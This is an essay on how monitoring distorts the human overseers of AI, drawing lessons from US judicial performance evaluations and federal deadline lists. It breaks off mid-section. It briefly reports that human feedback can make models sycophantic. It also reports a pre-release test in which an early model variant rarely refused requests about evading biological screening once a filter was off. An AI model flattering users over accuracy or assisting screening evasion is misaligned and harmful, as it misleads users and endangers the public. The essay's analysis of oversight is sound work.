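# Monitoring the human overseers of AI: lessons from performance measures for judges

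## What human overseers of AI do, and how monitoring can distort their judgment

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) employ many people to judge what their systems produce. Some compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Others check an AI system's decisions one at a time, or try to make a system misbehave. All of them are overseers, meaning people whose judgment helps to train, check, approve or stop an AI system.

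Employers need to know whether overseers of AI do their work well, so they count overseers' output, time them, test them and compare them with each other. This monitoring can distort overseers' judgment, because people change how they work once a score matters to them. Courts have faced the same problem for decades, and their record is much longer than the one on AI overseers. Several US states assess judges through surveys and courtroom observation, US federal bodies publish judges' delays or sample their decisions for error, and some European countries set output targets or have senior judges appraise junior ones. No study has directly tested whether findings about judges hold for people who oversee AI, so any lesson from the courts is an inference.

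### Raters, reviewers and red-teamers

A rater labels or compares AI outputs for pay, and developers use the labels to train or test models. A reviewer checks individual decisions or outputs and can approve, correct or reject them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. A red-teamer looks for ways a system can fail or a user can misuse it, so that the developer can fix the faults. Evaluators, some from outside the company, test a model before release and report what it can do.

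Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory by requiring people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. That standard is sensible but close to useless for assessing one person over one week. Because a harm that a reviewer prevented usually leaves no trace, and a rater's bad label goes unnoticed among thousands of others, employers measure things they can count instead.

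The workforce is large, and its pay varies widely. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) found job postings with pay ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 an hour for finance experts. By October, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

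*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from 凤凰网, describes the work of a Mercor contractor given the pseudonym Katya. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers never told her whose model she was training.

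### How their judgments reach a model

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. The model can then write fluently, but it has not yet been trained to give the answers people want. In the classic next step, raters choose between two answers to the same prompt. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes the common procedure, in which the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict such choices, and then uses its predictions as a reward signal while adjusting the chatbot. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

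An alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, drops the preference model and trains on the pairs themselves. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, used it to compare human labels with machine-made ones. For each pair, training lowers the quantity

−log σ(βΔ)

Here Δ measures how much more the adjusted model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the model did before adjustment. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Lowering the whole quantity requires raising Δ. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the rater read both answers, so a careless choice changes the model in the same way as a careful one.

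Contractors also shape models indirectly, by writing scoring guides called rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens this to designing the bar exam. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt against the rubric, and the developer reinforces whatever scored well, so a badly worded criterion affects every attempt. Barber and Denain's early-2026 post for the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews and messages with 18 people in the industry, reports that tasks typically cost $200 to $2,000 each. It also cites an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, so a cheap, faulty task can waste more money in computing than the developer paid for it.

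Red-teamers and evaluators matter most late in development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a panel of specialists who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and then scored "uplift", or how much it had helped them. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights on the level of a world-leading expert. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Partly on this evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for the experts whose scarcity holds back novel chemical and biological weapons.

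Outside testers can change a product before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early variant had rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening when the separate filtering layer was switched off. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in a backup safeguard. Findings about capability can also stop a general release. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted set of partners after a large jump in what the model could do.

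### What AI graders have taken over

By late 2026 AI systems do much of the grading that human raters once did. Barber and Denain found that the grader in reinforcement learning is typically automatic, either a program that tests the model's code or another language model that marks the attempt against a rubric. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists other ways to get more out of a small amount of human supervision, such as having a model produce preference data from a written list of principles, or training models as critics. Safety testing has also become partly automated, and Anthropic uses an automated audit to look for misbehaviour in its models. There seems to be no public figure for the share of grading that has moved from people to machines.

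Cost explains much of the shift. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human preference label at about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs for an earlier dataset, and that of a synthetic example at one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data, spending the same amount on both. On a helpfulness task, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data caught up for only two of the three models, and only at $13,000. It never caught up on a summarising task.

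The same team checked its AI judge against two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. The two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons. The AI judge agreed with each of them between 66% and 78% of the time. The sample is small, but it supports using the AI judge in place of one more person. It is weaker evidence that either the AI judge or the people judged correctly, because the two people often disagreed about the summaries.

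People still do the harder, less repetitive work. They write tasks and rubrics, check quality, give expert judgments in fields such as law and medicine, attack the models and decide whether to release them. *Who's in Charge?* still gives human feedback a central role in training. In safety assessment and mental health, where a verdict involves norms as well as facts, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses expert ratings as the standard for testing AI ratings. Machines now supply a growing share of the judgments, but each human judgment may matter more, because an error in a rubric or reference rating affects everything an AI grader scores with it.

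### Why overseers need monitoring, and what it can do to them

Overseers get tired, rush and sometimes cheat. 凤凰网 reports that after Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it offered her another with an induction meeting 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake. Contractors can now also cheat by having a chatbot do their checks, so the employer doesn't get the human judgment it paid for. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how a manager can make sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots.

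Bias is harder to see, because honest and diligent people have it too. *Who's in Charge?* notes that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Gaube and colleagues report that reviewers miss errors, fail to intervene, and add inaccuracies of their own. They worry most about arrangements that give a person responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used set of human preferences produced much worse models than another, even after standard cleaning. The collection method may be at fault rather than careless raters, but a developer would have missed the problem without checking.

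So the case for monitoring is strong. The trouble is what people do in response.

Metric-chasing means raising a measured score in ways that don't improve the work it is meant to measure, or that harm it. For example, a rater who earns more for finishing more items has a reason to skim. Conformity means reporting the judgment a rater expects others or superiors to hold instead of the rater's own. Employers encourage conformity when they score inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer to the same item. Gold questions, which are test items with answers fixed in advance, can have the same effect on a rater who thinks the official answer is wrong.

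Monitoring can also discourage candid dissent, in which overseers openly explain a disagreement to people who can act on it. This can happen even when every rating they record is honest. For example, a contractor may faithfully apply a bad rubric for weeks without saying that it is bad.

Anthropic's third chemist gave a 0 where the other two gave scores near the top of the scale, and Anthropic published the 0. It might be a mistake, or it might point to a weakness that the other two missed. A scheme that scored experts by their closeness to the panel would have marked this chemist down either way, and a chemist who knew about the scheme might have given a 2 instead.

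In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, so an employer who sets the target loses information about the work. The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further, arguing that the work itself suffers. The more weight a number has in social decisions, he wrote, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to track.

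### Effort divided between two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), is the standard mathematical treatment of how performance measures can distort work. Its leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. The article also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students test answers in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

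A small version of the model shows the mechanism. Suppose a rater divides effort between x1, which the employer measures (items finished, say), and x2, which it does not (care over hard cases). The rater chooses both to maximise

(1 + b)x1 + x2 − ½x1² − ½x2² − ½x1x2

The letter b is the reward for the measured task. The 1 in front of each task represents the satisfaction people take in doing a job properly; Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise assume that teachers teach some higher skills without extra pay. The squared terms make each further unit of effort more tiring than the last. The final term makes each task more tiring as the person does more of the other.

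At the best choice, doing a little more of either task brings no gain. This gives two equations, 1 + b = x1 + ½x2 and 1 = x2 + ½x1, whose solution is x1 = (2 + 4b)/3 and x2 = (2 − 2b)/3. Suppose the work is worth x1 + 3x2 to the employer, so that care counts three times as much as volume.

| Reward b | Measured effort x1 | Unmeasured effort x2 | Total effort | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
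| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rater works harder at every step, but the work is worth less. An employer who looked only at x1 would see output triple and think the scheme was working.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that care is worth a great deal: with these costs, the reward lowers the value of the work only if a unit of x2 is worth more than twice a unit of x1. The other is that the tasks compete. If speed and care helped each other, so that the last term had a plus sign, both efforts would start at 2, and a reward of 0.5 would raise them to 2.67 and 2.33. Holmstrom and Milgrom put the two conditions into one expression. When the second task is wholly unmeasured, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as

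B1 − B2 × C12/C22

B1 and B2 are the value of doing a little more of each task, C12 is how much doing more of one task makes the other harder, and C22 is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as more of it is done. In the example this comes to 1 − 3 × ½ = −½. Because the result is negative, the employer should pay nothing extra for volume and would ideally discourage it. Whether speed competes with care is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a rater sorting simple images and a chemist judging a weapons scenario.

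The two economists concluded that fixed pay can be best even where good measures exist, if the unmeasured part of the job is important enough. They also concluded that an employer can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, and that piece rates tend to need careful quality checks.

The appendix to *Nudges for Judges* (Petkun 2021) applies the model to US federal judges. Speed is the measured task, fairness is the unmeasured one, and faster judges are more likely to be promoted. Publishing a list of motions that have waited more than six months increases b. If speed and fairness conflict, the model predicts that judges will become faster and less fair. Appeal courts provide some check on fairness, but Petkun notes that appeals are costly and that appeal courts also make mistakes. These predictions follow from assumptions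 and still need to be tested against evidence about actual judges.

The model fits metric-chasing best. One can extend it to conformity by treating x1 as agreement with colleagues and x2 as independent thought, though that goes beyond what Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed. It fits silence poorly because a person may keep a doubt private out of fear, which the equations don't include.

### Judges as a comparison

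Judges are a useful comparison because their work, like that of AI overseers, is hard to measure. Rulings are easy to count and time, but a ruling alone doesn't show whether it was right. Courts prize decisional independence, the freedom to decide each case on its merits without reward or penalty for the result. AI developers also need honest ratings, because a rating influenced by a reward is a less reliable guide to what the overseer actually judged. Courts have also tried many kinds of monitoring, under different rules and over long periods, and researchers have studied some of them.

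The comparison with judges is weak in other respects. Most raters have no tenure. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began. A screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and every dismissal was abrupt. Most raters also have no duty to give reasons, and a click on the better of two answers leaves little to examine afterwards. They have no appeal court above them. Reviewers may correct their work, but a reviewer on the same contract is far less independent than a tribunal, and non-disclosure agreements like those Advisor Perspectives describes keep disputes out of public view.

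Scores that sway judges with secure jobs will probably sway contractors more if the contractors' next week of work depends on the score. This is less clear for contractors who expect the project to end whatever they score, since judges have long careers and reputations to protect. Outside evaluators resemble judges more than raters do, because a group such as SecureBio gives its reasons in public under its own name.

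Independence is also narrower for a rater than for a judge. A judge should resist instructions about how to decide a case, but a developer may properly tell raters what counts as a good answer, and a rater who ignores the rubric is doing the job badly. The developer needs raters to report honestly on whatever the rubric leaves open and to say when the rubric is wrong. Developers also have an advantage over courts because they can give the same item to several raters, while two trial judges almost never hear the same case.

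Four questions make it possible to set a survey about judges beside a hidden test for raters:

1. What does the scheme measure, and how close is that to the work that matters?
2. Who sees the result: the overseer alone, a manager, colleagues or the public?
3. What depends on it, such as pay, promotion, reappointment or the next contract? In the model, this is the size of b.
4. What changed once the scheme was in place, in the unmeasured work as well as the measured?

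## Performance evaluation of judges in US states

Judicial performance evaluation (JPE) is a formal programme in which a state gathers evidence about how each of its judges works, mostly through surveys and courtroom observation. States began running these programmes in the 1970s. In *National Perspectives on Judicial Performance Evaluation*, Kalil, Cornett and Swearingen (2024) counted them in 16 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. They wrote for the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System (IAALS), a research group at the University of Denver that promotes JPE and advises the states that use it.

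Several of these states hold retention elections, in which a judge has no opponent and voters decide only whether the judge stays. Most voters know very little about the judges on their ballot, so the state publishes its evaluations to help them choose.

### How Alaska, Colorado and Utah evaluate judges

Alaska's legislature authorised the evaluation of judges in 1976. The appendices to IAALS's *National Perspectives on Judicial Performance Evaluation* describe a seven-member council made up of three lawyers chosen by the bar association, three non-lawyers, and the chief justice, who chairs it. The council surveys all the state's active lawyers, along with police and probation officers, jurors and court staff. Social workers rate only judges who hear child welfare cases. Each judge fills in a self-evaluation. The council also checks records, including how often parties used their right to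 have the judge taken off a case, how often higher courts upheld the judge's decisions, and whether the state withheld the judge's pay over a late decision.

Colorado's state commission has five lawyers and six members of the public. Its evaluators use surveys, courtroom visits, caseload statistics, written decisions, a self-evaluation and an interview. They send the judge a draft report before publishing it, and the judge can comment and ask for a second interview. Arizona's constitution puts the state supreme court in charge of evaluating judges. IAALS prefers an office outside the judiciary, because the public may doubt a court that evaluates its own judges.

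Utah has such an office, and the Utah Legislature's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission Act* sets out its procedure in unusual detail. The governor and the state supreme court each appoint four of the 13 commissioners, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint two each. The director of a state criminal justice body holds the last seat. Sitting judges and legislators may not serve, and lawyers can hold at most six of the 12 appointed seats.

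An outside contractor surveys lawyers who have appeared before the judge, jurors who have served in the judge's courtroom and staff who have worked with the judge. The Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission sends out more than 20,000 surveys, according to its *JPEC Evaluations* (2025). Until the legislature revised the categories in 2026, respondents scored judges on legal ability, on temperament and integrity, and on administration, usually from 1 to 5. Only lawyers could score legal ability. The items in these categories were fairly concrete, such as courtesy to staff, preparation for oral argument and avoiding unnecessary delay.

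The commission also sends trained observers into courtrooms to look for neutrality, respect, trustworthiness and "voice", meaning that people get a chance to tell their side. Utah was the first state to require this by law, according to the American Judges Association's *Utah Courts and Procedural Fairness* (2011). Observation replaces the survey for some judges in local "justice courts", who see few lawyers.

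To pass, a judge must average at least 65% in every survey category and have no more than one public sanction in the current term. If a 1 counts as zero and a 5 as full marks, 65% is a score of 3.6. Passing creates only a presumption that the judge is good enough. Commissioners can overturn the presumption in either direction if they have substantial evidence against it, but six of them must agree and the report must explain why. A judge who failed a standard may speak at the meeting about their case. After an unfavourable decision, the judge has 15 days to reply in writing and request an interview. If the commission doesn't change its mind, it must print up to 100 words from the judge in its report.

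The results published for voters are short. For example, the Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *Statewide Retention Judge Overview* (2020) reports that Kirk Morgan, a juvenile court judge, scored 4.6 for legal ability and 4.8 in the other two categories. He received a pass for procedural fairness, 98% of survey respondents recommended keeping him, and the commission unanimously agreed.

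Utah judges see their reports at least 45 days before the deadline to declare that they will run. If they don't run, the report stays confidential, so most judges with a bad report leave quietly. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Only one Utah judge on this year’s ballot received a negative review* (2026) describes Trent Nelson, a Weber County justice court judge, as the first in a decade to try to keep his job after a negative review. *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman* (Gehrke, 2026) reported that he was losing by 54% to 46% in early returns on election night. The other 56 judges on the ballot all kept their seats.

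When judges resign quietly after a poor evaluation, the programme looks more lenient than it is, because voters see nearly every remaining judge pass and may conclude that the commission approves everyone. Kalil (2025), in *Recommendations for Modernizing Judicial Performance Evaluation*, suggests that states publish the total number of judges who resign, without naming them. Colorado already reports similar figures. In 2024, 116 judges stood for retention, and commissions evaluated four more who did not stand. Outsiders cannot tell from these totals whether the four left because of their evaluations.

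### Judging how a judge works, and not who wins

In all these programmes, evaluators assess how a judge handles a case, not whether they agree with the ruling. Kalil explains that if a ruling could lower a judge's score, the judge would have a motive to rule in popular ways, which would undermine decisional independence. Parties who think a ruling is wrong can appeal. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, developed the criteria that most programmes started from: legal knowledge, impartiality, clear communication, temperament and administrative capacity.

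Process criteria work best when respondents rate things they saw. Kalil recommends replacing a general question about whether a judge is "professional" with questions about whether the judge started on time, seemed bored or spoke disrespectfully. Judges can also see from the answers what they could change.

Neutral questions can still get biased answers. A lawyer who has just lost a case may sincerely remember the judge as unprepared. Some questions also come close to the substance of rulings. Utah's survey, for example, covered adherence to precedent and the judge's understanding of a ruling's practical effects. In the IAALS survey, judges from several states said that people used the forms to complain about results.

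The obvious outcome measure is the reversal rate, or how often higher courts overturn a judge's decisions. Alaska publishes it, with figures for comparison. Kalil advises against relying on it because some reversals have nothing to do with the judge's performance. The rate also depends on the denominator. If a judge decides 1,000 cases, the losing side appeals in 20, and the higher court reverses four, the reversal rate is 20% of appeals but only 0.4% of decisions. Lawyers' choices about which cases to appeal affect both figures. Kalil would rather have evaluators read one reversed decision alongside the higher court's reasons. That takes longer, but it can show whether the judge made a careless mistake or took a reasonable view of an unsettled question.

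Utah is nonetheless reconsidering, and the Utah Legislature's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Amendments* (2026) require the commission to study reversals and report to legislators. According to IAALS, the study concerns "abuse of discretion" rulings, in which an appeal court finds that a trial judge went beyond the wide latitude the law allows. Such rulings are probably a better sign of poor judging than reversals in general, but evaluating judges on them would also give trial judges a new reason to conform by avoiding decisions that higher courts might dislike.

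The people who apply the criteria matter as much as the criteria. In 2025, after Utah courts had ruled against the Republican-led legislature on abortion and other matters, legislators proposed several changes to how judges keep their jobs. One bill would have let a legislative committee weigh in on individual judges before retention elections, and another would have required judges to win two-thirds of the vote. Both failed (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). But the Utah Legislature's *Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission Act* no longer bars each appointing authority from choosing more than half its commissioners from one party. All 13 commissioners could therefore be Republicans (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). State auditors have since recommended that lawmakers consider adding legislative and executive members to the oversight of the courts, according to KSL's *Auditors say Utah courts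 need more oversight, accountability*.

Utah's example shows that politicians who dislike a court's rulings can change who evaluates its judges without changing the criteria, but it isn't evidence that the state's commissioners have become partisan.

### Public and private results

States differ widely in who sees an evaluation and what depends on it. The table draws on the programme descriptions from IAALS.

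| State | Who sees an individual judge's result | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | The public | Retention vote |
| Colorado | The judge at mid-term; the public before an election | Improvement, then retention vote |
| Utah | The judge and court leaders at mid-term; the public if the judge runs again | Improvement, then retention vote |
| Virginia | The judge and, for trial judges, a retired mentor at first; legislators and the public at the end of the term | Improvement, then reappointment by the legislature |
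| Hawaii | The judge, the chief justice and a review panel | Improvement, retention and promotion |
| Idaho | The judge, in discussion with another judge | Improvement |
| Massachusetts | The judge; never the public | Improvement |

Federal judges face no compulsory evaluation of this kind. A judge can ask the Federal Judicial Center to survey lawyers who have practised before them, and only that judge sees the answers.

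Judges can more easily take criticism seriously when it is private and does not threaten their jobs, and several judges told IAALS that private feedback with a mentor would help them more than a public report. Public reports let voters act on evaluators' findings but can make judges defensive. Colorado, Utah and New Mexico try to get both benefits by keeping the mid-term evaluation private and publishing the later one. The separation is incomplete in Utah, where the presiding judge also receives the mid-term report and the commission may consult it when preparing the public one.

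In a 2014 article that IAALS summarises, Jennifer Elek, David Rottman and Brian Cutler doubt that one programme can serve every purpose well. They argue that combining purposes can lower the quality of both the ratings and the feedback. Respondents may well also answer differently depending on the purpose. A lawyer might tell a judge privately that hearings run late, but not mention it in a survey that could lead to the judge losing the job, or exaggerate it to make that more likely.

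### Bias against women and minority judges

In *Are Judicial Performance Evaluations Fair to Women and Minorities?* (2011), Rebecca Gill, Sylvia Lazos and Mallory Waters looked for bias in lawyers' survey ratings of judges in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. Women and minority judges scored consistently and significantly lower than otherwise comparable men and white judges, and objective measures of performance could not explain the differences.

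A newspaper ran that survey in a state without an official programme, so defenders of JPE could blame the gaps on a poor questionnaire. Gill's *Implicit Bias in Judicial Performance Evaluations* (2014) addressed this possibility by examining lawyer surveys that followed the American Bar Association's guidelines, and still found gaps by sex and race.

Both studies are observational and lack an independent measure of how good each judge is, so some unmeasured difference in performance could explain part of a gap. But sceptics would need to say what that difference is and why it keeps favouring the same groups. Until they do, bias is the more plausible explanation. Judges' own accounts also suggest bias. One told IAALS that she received remarks about her appearance and whether she was "acting nice enough", and a judge of colour described offensive comments about race.

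Gill's explanation, as IAALS reports it, is that many people picture a judge in terms that fit their stereotype of a white man, and vague questions let that picture influence scores. Anonymous respondents who answer quickly, long after the hearing, are more likely to fall back on a general impression. Elek and her colleagues add that surveys often cover traits, which are hard to measure and hard for a judge to change, rather than behaviour.

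Collecting more replies reduces random error but not bias. If individual ratings of a judge have a standard deviation of one point, the random error in an average of n ratings is about 1/√n, or 0.2 points with 25 replies and 0.1 with 100. But if lawyers as a group rate women 0.3 points too low, the average stays 0.3 points too low at any sample size, and more replies only make the unfair score look more reliable.

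Low response rates cause a separate problem, because unhappy people may be more likely to reply. For example, if 100 of the 1,000 people who pass through a courtroom leave angry, and 20% of them reply but only 2% of the rest do, the judge gets 20 hostile replies and 18 friendly ones. Most of the feedback is negative even though 90% of the people had no complaint. Hawaii reports on a judge only after 18 replies, and Massachusetts only after 25 from lawyers. These minimums reduce random error but don't correct for who chooses to reply.

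### Remedies and the evidence for them

The remedy with the best evidence is structured free recall, in which respondents write down good and bad things they saw the person do before they give any scores. Cara Bauer and Boris Baltes tested this on 247 students in a laboratory study, *Reducing the Effects of Gender Stereotypes on Performance Evaluations* (2002). Students with traditional stereotypes rated women more negatively and less accurately, and the recall exercise removed the effect. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to lawyers who have just lost a case, because they have much more at stake than students in an experiment.

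Kalil also recommends surveying more than lawyers, and cites earlier IAALS work that found more pronounced bias in states that surveyed lawyers alone. Other differences between the states could also explain that result. Other proposals include asking how often a behaviour occurred, giving lawyers training credit for a session on implicit bias, and checking results regularly for gaps by race or sex. Missouri's evaluators review judges without knowing who they are. This could prevent bias among the evaluators, but the lawyers who fill in the surveys know whom they are rating.

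Some states remove threats and personal attacks before the judge sees the comments. They have also found that a warning on the form reduces such comments. Screening spares judges distress, but it may leave the bias in place if any low scores from the people who wrote the insults still count.

Kalil cites no before-and-after study in which a redesigned survey closed the gap between groups of judges, so the remedies states are adopting are sensible but mostly untested in courts. States could test them cheaply by giving half the lawyers the old form and half the new one, then comparing the gaps.

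Courtroom observation adds evidence from people with no stake in the case, but judges may behave better while observers are present. Kalil suggests at least two visits by different people, or reviewing recordings. Recordings are probably better, because a judge can't know in advance which hearing an evaluator will choose.

### What judges think of being evaluated

Kalil and colleagues surveyed judges in eight states between December 2021 and February 2022. Of 1,793 judges, 658 (36.7%) responded. The response rate ranged from 49.2% in Utah to 6.7% in Massachusetts, so the results are weak evidence about Massachusetts judges.

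| Judges' view | Share |
|---|---|
| Satisfied with the process overall | 68.1% |
| Evaluation helped their professional development | 72.1% |
| It assesses their strengths and weaknesses fairly | 59.1% |
| It increases their accountability to the public | 63.6% |
| It helps the public understand their work | 33.5% |
| It increases their independence | 26.6% |
| They have specific concerns about the process | 58.7% |

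The figure on independence doesn't show how many judges felt threatened by JPE, because the researchers asked only whether JPE increases independence. Judges who thought it made no difference would also disagree. An earlier IAALS survey of Colorado judges, from 2008, counted those judges separately. About 44% of trial judges said that evaluation had no effect on their independence, and another 29% said that it increased it. Among appeal judges, the figures were 41% and 24%. At most about 27% of trial judges and 35% of appeal judges could therefore have thought that evaluation harmed their independence, which is a large minority for a programme meant to protect it.

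Judges' written comments in the newer survey were more negative than their scores. Researchers coded 435 comments as negative and 198 as positive, excluding answers to a question that asked directly for concerns. Judges described the process as "dreaded" and "degrading". Some said that fear of a bad evaluation could affect rulings, and one reported seeing lawyers coordinate their comments to get a judge a negative recommendation. These are allegations from anonymous respondents, and we can't tell from the survey how common these problems are. People with complaints may also write more comments, as judges point out about the lawyers who evaluate them.

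Another gap in the evidence is that the researchers surveyed only sitting judges, which excluded anyone who had already left the bench after a bad evaluation.

Judges' views of particular tools are useful for designing evaluations. Among judges whose states used each tool, 94.5% found juror surveys helpful, 90.6% staff surveys, 86.6% reports from courtroom observers, 83.9% lawyer surveys, and only 44.0% public hearings. Judges may favor juror surveys because jurors have no stake in the verdict and watch the judge for the whole trial, though jurors may also just give kinder ratings.

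Of the 472 judges who gave a definite answer, 38.1% said that nobody ever worked with them on improving after an evaluation. Judges also complained that objecting to criticism might count against them. If judges are punished for objecting, they will be less candid about the scheme's faults. Kalil therefore recommends mentors and personal development plans, and says that judges should be able to challenge a report before publication. If evaluators reject the challenge, the judge's statement should appear with the report.

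Kalil also recommends that states tell voters a judge "meets" or "does not meet" standards, because "retain" sounds like an instruction on how to vote. Another proposal is to add a criterion for a judge's efforts to improve the justice system, such as committee work or mentoring. This seems risky because committee work is easier to see than careful reasoning, so judges who want a better report may do more of it and spend less time on their cases. Kalil anticipates part of the problem and suggests giving the criterion a different weight from the rest.

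### Whether evaluation changes judging

Supporters make a reasonable case for judicial performance evaluation (JPE). Rebecca Love Kourlis and Jordan Singer argued in 2007 that it gives voters useful information, teaches the public what good judging looks like, and gives judges feedback they would otherwise never get. David Brody argued in 2008 that it may help elections hold judges accountable. According to the IAALS review of this work, Brody found that judges with better evaluations tend to win more votes and that poor evaluations often prompt judges to retire, but he accepted that the overall effect is hard to assess. In Utah, lower-scoring judges also received smaller shares of "yes" votes, according to the Judicial Performance Evaluation Commission's *2023 Report to the Community*.

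Critics reply that the scores may not measure good judging. If lawyers underrate women and minority judges, a programme that persuades low scorers to leave will remove some good judges along with the bad ones. Outsiders can't easily check this when reports are confidential, because the public never sees the scores of judges who left.

There is very little causal evidence that evaluation changes how judges do their work. Nearly three-quarters of the judges in the IAALS survey said that evaluation gave them information they could use to improve, but nobody has shown that their later hearings were fairer or their opinions clearer. The link between scores and votes doesn't show that evaluation has an effect either, since voters might have turned against a rude or slow judge without a report. JPE could also improve a bench by prompting weak judges to leave, without changing how anyone else works.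 To find out, researchers would need to compare evaluated judges with similar judges who were not evaluated, using a measure of quality that does not come from the evaluation.

There is better evidence on how facing voters can affect judges' decisions. In *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania, where sitting trial judges face retention votes. They found that judges gave harsher sentences as their next election approached, and attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of additional prison time to this effect. They argued that voters notice a sentence that looks too lenient more readily than one that is too harsh. In *Crime, Punishment, and Politics* (2013), Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a similar pattern in Washington State, where opponents can run against a judge. Sentences for serious crimes there were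 about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning.

Neither state appears on the IAALS list of official JPE programmes, so these results concern elections, not evaluation. A trusted report might protect a judge by giving voters something to consider besides one notorious sentencing decision. Gehrke reports that in November 2026 close to 80% of Utah voters voted to keep Jill Pohlman, a supreme court justice with no negative evaluation, although conservative Republicans had campaigned against her. But Utah voters keep almost every judge, and nobody knows how she would have done without the report.

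## Deadlines and quotas for US federal judges

It is unclear from state evaluation programmes whether monitoring changes how judges decide cases. The evidence from two federal schemes is clearer, because researchers could compare many similar cases that judges decided under different amounts of pressure. One is a public list of overdue rulings by judges who hold their jobs for life. The other was a yearly quota for immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department and can lose their jobs.

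### The six-month list

Federal district judges run trials in the ordinary federal courts. They have life tenure, and Congress cannot cut their pay, so it has few ways to hurry them. In the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, Congress tried to embarrass slow judges into deciding faster. Every 31 March and 30 September, the courts' administrative office must publish how many motions (formal requests for a ruling) each judge has left undecided for more than six months, and name the cases. The list also covers trials without a jury that have waited six months for a decision, and civil cases open for three years.

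A task force at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had proposed a stricter system of quarterly reports on motions older than 30, 60 and 90 days. Some judges disliked the whole idea. James Oakes, then chief judge of a federal appeal court, complained that reformers were generalising from a few colleagues who had fallen behind.

The Act sets no penalty for appearing on the list, but judges still care about it. One told researchers that "no judge likes being on this 'report of shame'", according to Suja Thomas's 2018 review for Jotwell, *Take Down the List*. A large backlog can also have practical consequences. In 2017, according to *Nudges for Judges*, a chief judge in Mississippi stopped sending new civil cases to a colleague who had more than fifty motions over six months old.

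The list records only what is overdue on publication day. A judge who rules on a ten-month-old motion on 30 March keeps it off the next day's list. Law Street Media's *The Two Days of the Year When Most Summary Judgment Orders are Filed* reports huge spikes in rulings on 31 March and 30 September. In 2018 a federal appeal court suggested that a trial judge had hastily written a three-line order, dated 31 March, to avoid the "stigma" of the list.

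### An experiment made by the calendar

A spike in rulings before the deadline doesn't show that judges work faster overall, since some may hold back rulings until the last week. Nor does it show that their rulings get worse. To test either possibility, researchers need to compare similar motions with different deadlines, which the rules happen to create.

The six months begin after a 30-day grace period, so a motion must be about seven months old on publication day to be listed. In Jotwell's example, a judge had 214 days, until 31 March 2012, to keep a motion filed on 29 August 2011 off the list. A motion filed on 31 August was too recent for the March list, so the judge had 397 days. The two motions should otherwise be similar, because lawyers have little reason to pick one date over the other. A regression discontinuity design therefore compares motions filed just before and just after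 the cut-off.

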